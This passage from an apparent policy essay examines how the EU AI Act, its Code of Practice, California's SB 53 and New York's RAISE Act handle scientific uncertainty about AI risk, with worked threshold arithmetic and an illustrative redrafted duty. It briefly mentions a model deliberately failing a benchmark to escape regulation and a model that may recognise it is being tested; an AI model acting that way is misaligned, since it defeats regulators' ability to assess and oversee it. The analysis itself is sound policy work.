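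A provider above the threshold can rebut this presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", as Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty*. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data. Stronger evidence can therefore change a model's status in either direction. But the Act doesn't specify what probability of harm would be low enough to rebut the presumption, so a provider that puts the chance of serious harm at 2% can't tell whether its argument could succeed. The US rule on storing reactor fuel, by contrast, lists what an operator has to show.

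The threshold also makes no allowance for measurement error. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate the operations used in training. One starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *L* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *H* the top speed of each, *L* the length of the training run and *U* the share of the top speed that the chips achieved. The other starts from the model:

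*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters active at each step and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of error, but someone would have to decide whom it favours. If the true figure could be half or double the estimate, a cautious rule would apply from an estimate of 5 × 10^24 and a lenient one from 2 × 10^25. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, training runs would reach the cautious rule's starting point about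 a year before the lenient one's.

The link between training computation and danger is much less certain than the arithmetic. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, then after two years a model trained with only 1.1 × 10^24 operations could match an earlier one trained with 10^25, and the presumption would not apply to it. Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, but that computation happens after training and so doesn't count toward the threshold.

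### Who revises the threshold, and when

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art". It would do this through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission must therefore follow the evidence, but it has no deadline and decides for itself when a change is necessary.

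Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the rules to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and officials to review the threshold twice a year. They add that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while better defences in society and a shortage of officials are reasons to raise it.

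They also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at one-tenth of the largest known training run, so that nobody can neglect to update it. But such a threshold would depend on how large a model is compared with its rivals, not on how dangerous it is. If a trial showed that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help people build weapons, the threshold would still rise above them once somebody trained a large enough model.

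In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study in the same series, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose testing abilities directly. They observe that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In earlier research, three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in scores. They use this pattern to weight several benchmarks, add up a model's scores and compare the total with that of a reference model. Their example reference model is GPT-4o, from 2024, which would now be a very low threshold. They recommend updating the tests and the reference model every six months.

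Testing models on benchmarks is closer to what the Act is about than counting operations, and the duty would depend on the evidence about each model. But benchmarks are easier to cheat. To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exempt a model that does badly on individual benchmarks, so a provider might only need its model to fail one test on purpose. They propose countermeasures, but counting operations avoids this problem because a model's answers don't change the size of its training run.

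The threshold has not changed so far. In July 2025 MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models individually, which Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reported. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, although tens of models were about to exceed the existing one (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In July the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*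 (2026), but Holistic AI lists the text of Article 51 as unchanged since its adoption.

The French and German argument is about costs, which should factor into the decision but are not evidence about danger. If the Commission raises the threshold, it should publish how much of the change is based on new evidence and how much is meant to relieve firms. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell which later findings should reverse it.

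### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) deals with uncertainty more thoroughly than any of the laws. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Only formal European standards would create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's own duties by fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

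**Estimating risk.** Under Measure 3.4, providers "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They may use numbers or words, and one of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The Code doesn't define "unlikely", so one provider could use it for 3% and another for 30%. A short table could define seven such probability words. The Code is more precise about attackers. It defines one kind that a company's security should withstand as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

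Under Measure 4.1, providers set risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model ability, and explain how the tiers keep risk acceptable. When they apply the tiers, they must add a safety margin that allows for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". For example, the model might improve after the assessment, testers might have failed to draw out everything it can do, or safeguards might fail.

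Weaker evidence leads to a stricter duty here. Suppose a tier begins at a time horizon of eight hours, and a provider's earlier models turned out to have horizons up to 1.5 times its first estimates. Dividing eight by 1.5 gives a trigger of 5.3 hours. If better testing reduced that maximum ratio to 1.1, the trigger could rise to 7.3 hours.

But each provider chooses its own margin, which only has to be "appropriate". A provider with poor tests could also choose 7.3 hours, and officials would have trouble proving that it had broken the Code. Officials can see the reasoning, because providers must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with details of the margins. The Code mentions the accuracy of earlier assessments only as an example of what a margin might take into account. Requiring providers to list their past estimates beside the later results would give officials a record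 to check.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable. Like the trigger in Anthropic's policy, this one depends on a forecast, but "soon" is not defined.

Under the Code, providers normally need independent outside evaluators. If they search early and can't find qualified ones, they may continue without them, but must allow for the "additional uncertainty" when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because it counts missing evidence against the product, and many laws lack one like it. The Code again lets the provider decide how much to allow for the uncertainty.

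Providers must report a serious incident if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused it, so they can't wait for proof. The deadline depends on the type of harm and not on how strong the suspicion is. Providers have two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

**Expiry.** The Code requires the report on each model to list foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the provider must update the report. Providers must also update reports on their most capable models every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will come out within a month. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

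### Forecasts as a legal duty

Measure 1.1 requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and providers must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. A provider could estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. Officials could later score these forecasts for accuracy, as they could with the predictions of British intelligence analysts.

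The forecast triggers no restriction, which gives providers less reason to skew it but also limits its use. If a provider's estimate of the date moved from 2029 to next spring, Measure 1.1 alone would require it only to update a document. The duty to act comes from the word "soon" in Measure 4.2. A better clause would tie that duty to the forecast, for example by requiring a provider to have the next tier's security in place once the chance of reaching that tier within six months exceeds 20%.

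Providers may also take into account "aggregate forecasts" that they produce with other companies, which the Code's signatory taskforce discussed in March 2026. Pooling forecasts lets companies contribute without revealing their own plans, and it averages out some individual errors. However, a government that wants to be ready for the first model to reach a tier needs an estimate of when that model will arrive, and an average of companies' forecasts doesn't provide one.

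Suppose four companies each see a 20% chance of getting there within six months. The average is 20%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%.

If all four companies depend on the same breakthrough, the probability that at least one succeeds is only 20%. The average also doesn't show whether one company is far ahead. Estimates of 65%, 5%, 5% and 5% also average 20%, but the probability that at least one company succeeds is then about 70%, assuming independence. An aggregate forecast should therefore include the chance that any company reaches the tier and how much the companies' progress depends on the same things.

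### Does the Act only postpone the decision?

Carey argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" scientific uncertainty about AI instead of resolving it, by turning it into a stable legal category called systemic risk. In Carey's view, the training threshold doesn't identify the danger. It is based on past models, officials will have to keep changing it, and each change postpones the real decision. The Act leaves the content of systemic risk to a Code that the regulated companies help write. It also focuses on models, so a product built on a risky model may face few duties itself.

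The complaint about the threshold confuses certainty about a company's legal position with certainty about a model's danger. A company usually knows weeks before a large training run whether it will pass 10^25 operations, so it can predict its legal position well, even though the number is a poor guide to danger. Carey also objects that the threshold wrongly assumes smaller models are safe. The Act does allow the Commission to designate smaller models too, and its Recital 111 notes that people may understand a model's abilities better after its release. But the Commission has put off work on the criteria for designating them, so Carey's objection is stronger in practice than the Act's text suggests.

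One of Carey's own examples supports a different conclusion. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the theory because taking the largest fish leaves a weaker breeding stock. A law that treated the theory as settled would keep doing harm until someone noticed. It would have been better for the law to describe the theory as provisional and set a date for checking it, which is another way to make uncertainty part of the law.

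Carey's point about delegation holds up best. Carey was criticizing the Code's third draft, which moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". In the final version, providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. More importantly, providers still choose their own tiers and margins and judge for themselves what is acceptable. How sure a company has to be before it releases a dangerous product is mostly a decision about other people's safety. The cost-based threshold gives no reason to leave that decision to the company, which gains from the release and bears only part of the harm.

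### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The two legislatures had much the same science to work from, so the tenfold difference shows how much a threshold depends on policy choices.

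Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to recognize dangerous abilities, and review it every year. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets a minimum for the harm (*H* in the cost-based threshold) but leaves the probability (*p*) open to interpretation, so one developer could treat a 0.1% chance as material and another could ignore a 3% chance.

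Most of SB 53's duties are the same whatever the evidence shows. A developer must publish a framework and a summary whether it thinks its model is probably dangerous or is sure the model is safe. Incident reports are an exception. Developers normally have 15 days to file one, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This clause might do more than any other to preserve qualifiers. Suppose a company's analysts write "low risk (low confidence, because the model may recognize tests)" and the company publishes only "low risk". A court might well consider that misleading, which would give developers a legal reason to keep the qualifier.

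The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, so the old threshold remains if lawmakers ignore the advice.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Whether a release was barred would have depended on the evidence about that model, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure-based law, with 72 hours to report incidents. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

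Federal policy could override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress or a court can displace one. Anyone who has to comply with either act should check whether it has been displaced or amended since 2025.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will determine whether uncertainty matters under the accord. If they only require a company to have a safety team, its duties won't depend on what the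 team finds. AI auditors could use a simple confidence scale, as financial auditors already do when they distinguish "reasonable" from "limited" assurance.

The table compares the laws and the Code with the devices that regulators use in other fields.

| Device | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious end of an estimate** | No | Optional, as part of the safety margin | No |
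| **Safety margin** | No | Required, but providers choose the width | No |
| **Required level of probability** | None | Providers estimate a probability, but no level is set | None |
| **Burden of proof** | On the provider above 10^25 operations | On the provider to justify release | On the state to prove a violation |
| **Duties that grow with the evidence** | Only by moving a model into or out of the systemic-risk group | Yes, through risk tiers | Mostly no |
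| **Review** | "When necessary" | Every six months for top models, and after certain events | Yearly advice on definitions in California |
| **Statement of uncertainty** | No | Mostly for officials | Not required, but misleading statements are illegal in California |

### A redrafted duty

A single clause can include a finding's likelihood and confidence and make the duty depend on them. The example below adapts the invented finding about novices introduced at the start, and none of it comes from an existing or proposed law. A "qualifying trial" is an independent laboratory trial that the organizers registered in advance and ran with the model's safeguards switched off.

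> **Illustrative draft**
>
> 1. This article rests on the finding that leading AI models very likely (90–100%) raise novices' success at the listed laboratory tasks at least 1.5-fold (medium confidence, because trials are few and small).
> 2. While the scientific panel rates this finding "likely" (66–100%) or higher, a developer must screen requests about the listed tasks, unless a qualifying trial puts the upper end of the 95% interval for its model's effect below 1.5.
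> 3. A developer must limit help with these tasks to vetted users if a qualifying trial puts the lower end of that interval at 1.5 or above, or if the panel has high confidence in the finding and the model has had no qualifying trial.
> 4. While the panel's confidence is medium or lower, the developers covered by paragraph 2 must jointly pay for at least one qualifying trial a year.
> 5. The panel must rate the finding again every six months and after each qualifying trial. The last rating stands until then.

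The likelihood rating determines who has to prove what. As long as the panel rates the finding at least "likely", the law presumes that a model helps novices, and the developer has to show otherwise. If the panel lowered its rating to "unlikely", a duty would apply only if a trial showed the danger. The confidence level determines how heavy the default duty is and whether developers must pay for more evidence. The figure of 1.5 is a political choice about how much help is too much.

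The quality of each trial matters too. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If precision improves with the square root of the number of participants, the draft works out as follows:

| Participants | Estimate that lifts the screening duty | Estimate that triggers vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | Below 0.80 | Above 2.8 |
| 760 | Below 1.13 | Above 2.0 |

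With their estimate of 1.4, the developer would have to screen requests in either case. A larger trial narrows the range in which the law's default applies.

A small trial won't free a developer from screening, because the result would have to suggest that novices did worse with the model. But a small trial can let the developer of a dangerous model avoid the heavier duty. If a model really doubled novices' success, a trial of 153 people would seldom produce an estimate above 2.8. The law would therefore also need a minimum trial size. If a model had no effect, a trial of about 760 people would have an 80% chance of showing that.

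A developer could also repeat the trial until it got the result it wanted. If the true effect is exactly 1.5, each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly lifting the duty, and ten trials have a 22% chance of doing so at least once. Registering trials in advance helps only if officials combine the results of all of them. Companies would also lobby the panel over "likely" and "unlikely", as delegates do at the IPCC. For the first time, a great deal of money would depend on the outcome.

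**Enforceability.** An official can check whether a developer screens requests and which side of 1.5 an interval falls on, but judging the quality of a trial takes specialists. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, who could rate trials (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). So far the AI Office has relied mainly on compliance talks with companies (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). A fixed number would leave less to negotiate in those talks than the word "appropriate" does.

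Letting unelected scientists in effect decide when legal duties apply also raises a constitutional problem. The draft reduces this problem by fixing the consequences of each rating in advance, so the panel judges only the evidence. A legislature could also require a minister to confirm each rating, though this would cause some delay and more lobbying.

If each participant costs $10,000, a trial of 760 people costs $7.6 million. Four large developers could easily split that, but a small company couldn't pay for its own trial. It could instead rely on someone else's trial if its model is no more capable than the one tested, as the Code already allows for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Timing is harder to fix, because many models would be out of date before their results arrived.

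For the next few years, most developers would probably only screen the requests. A one-sentence law requiring screening, with a review date, would achieve almost the same thing for much less money. The longer draft is worth the trouble mainly for vetted access, which would shut out students and small laboratories if the finding turned out to be wrong.
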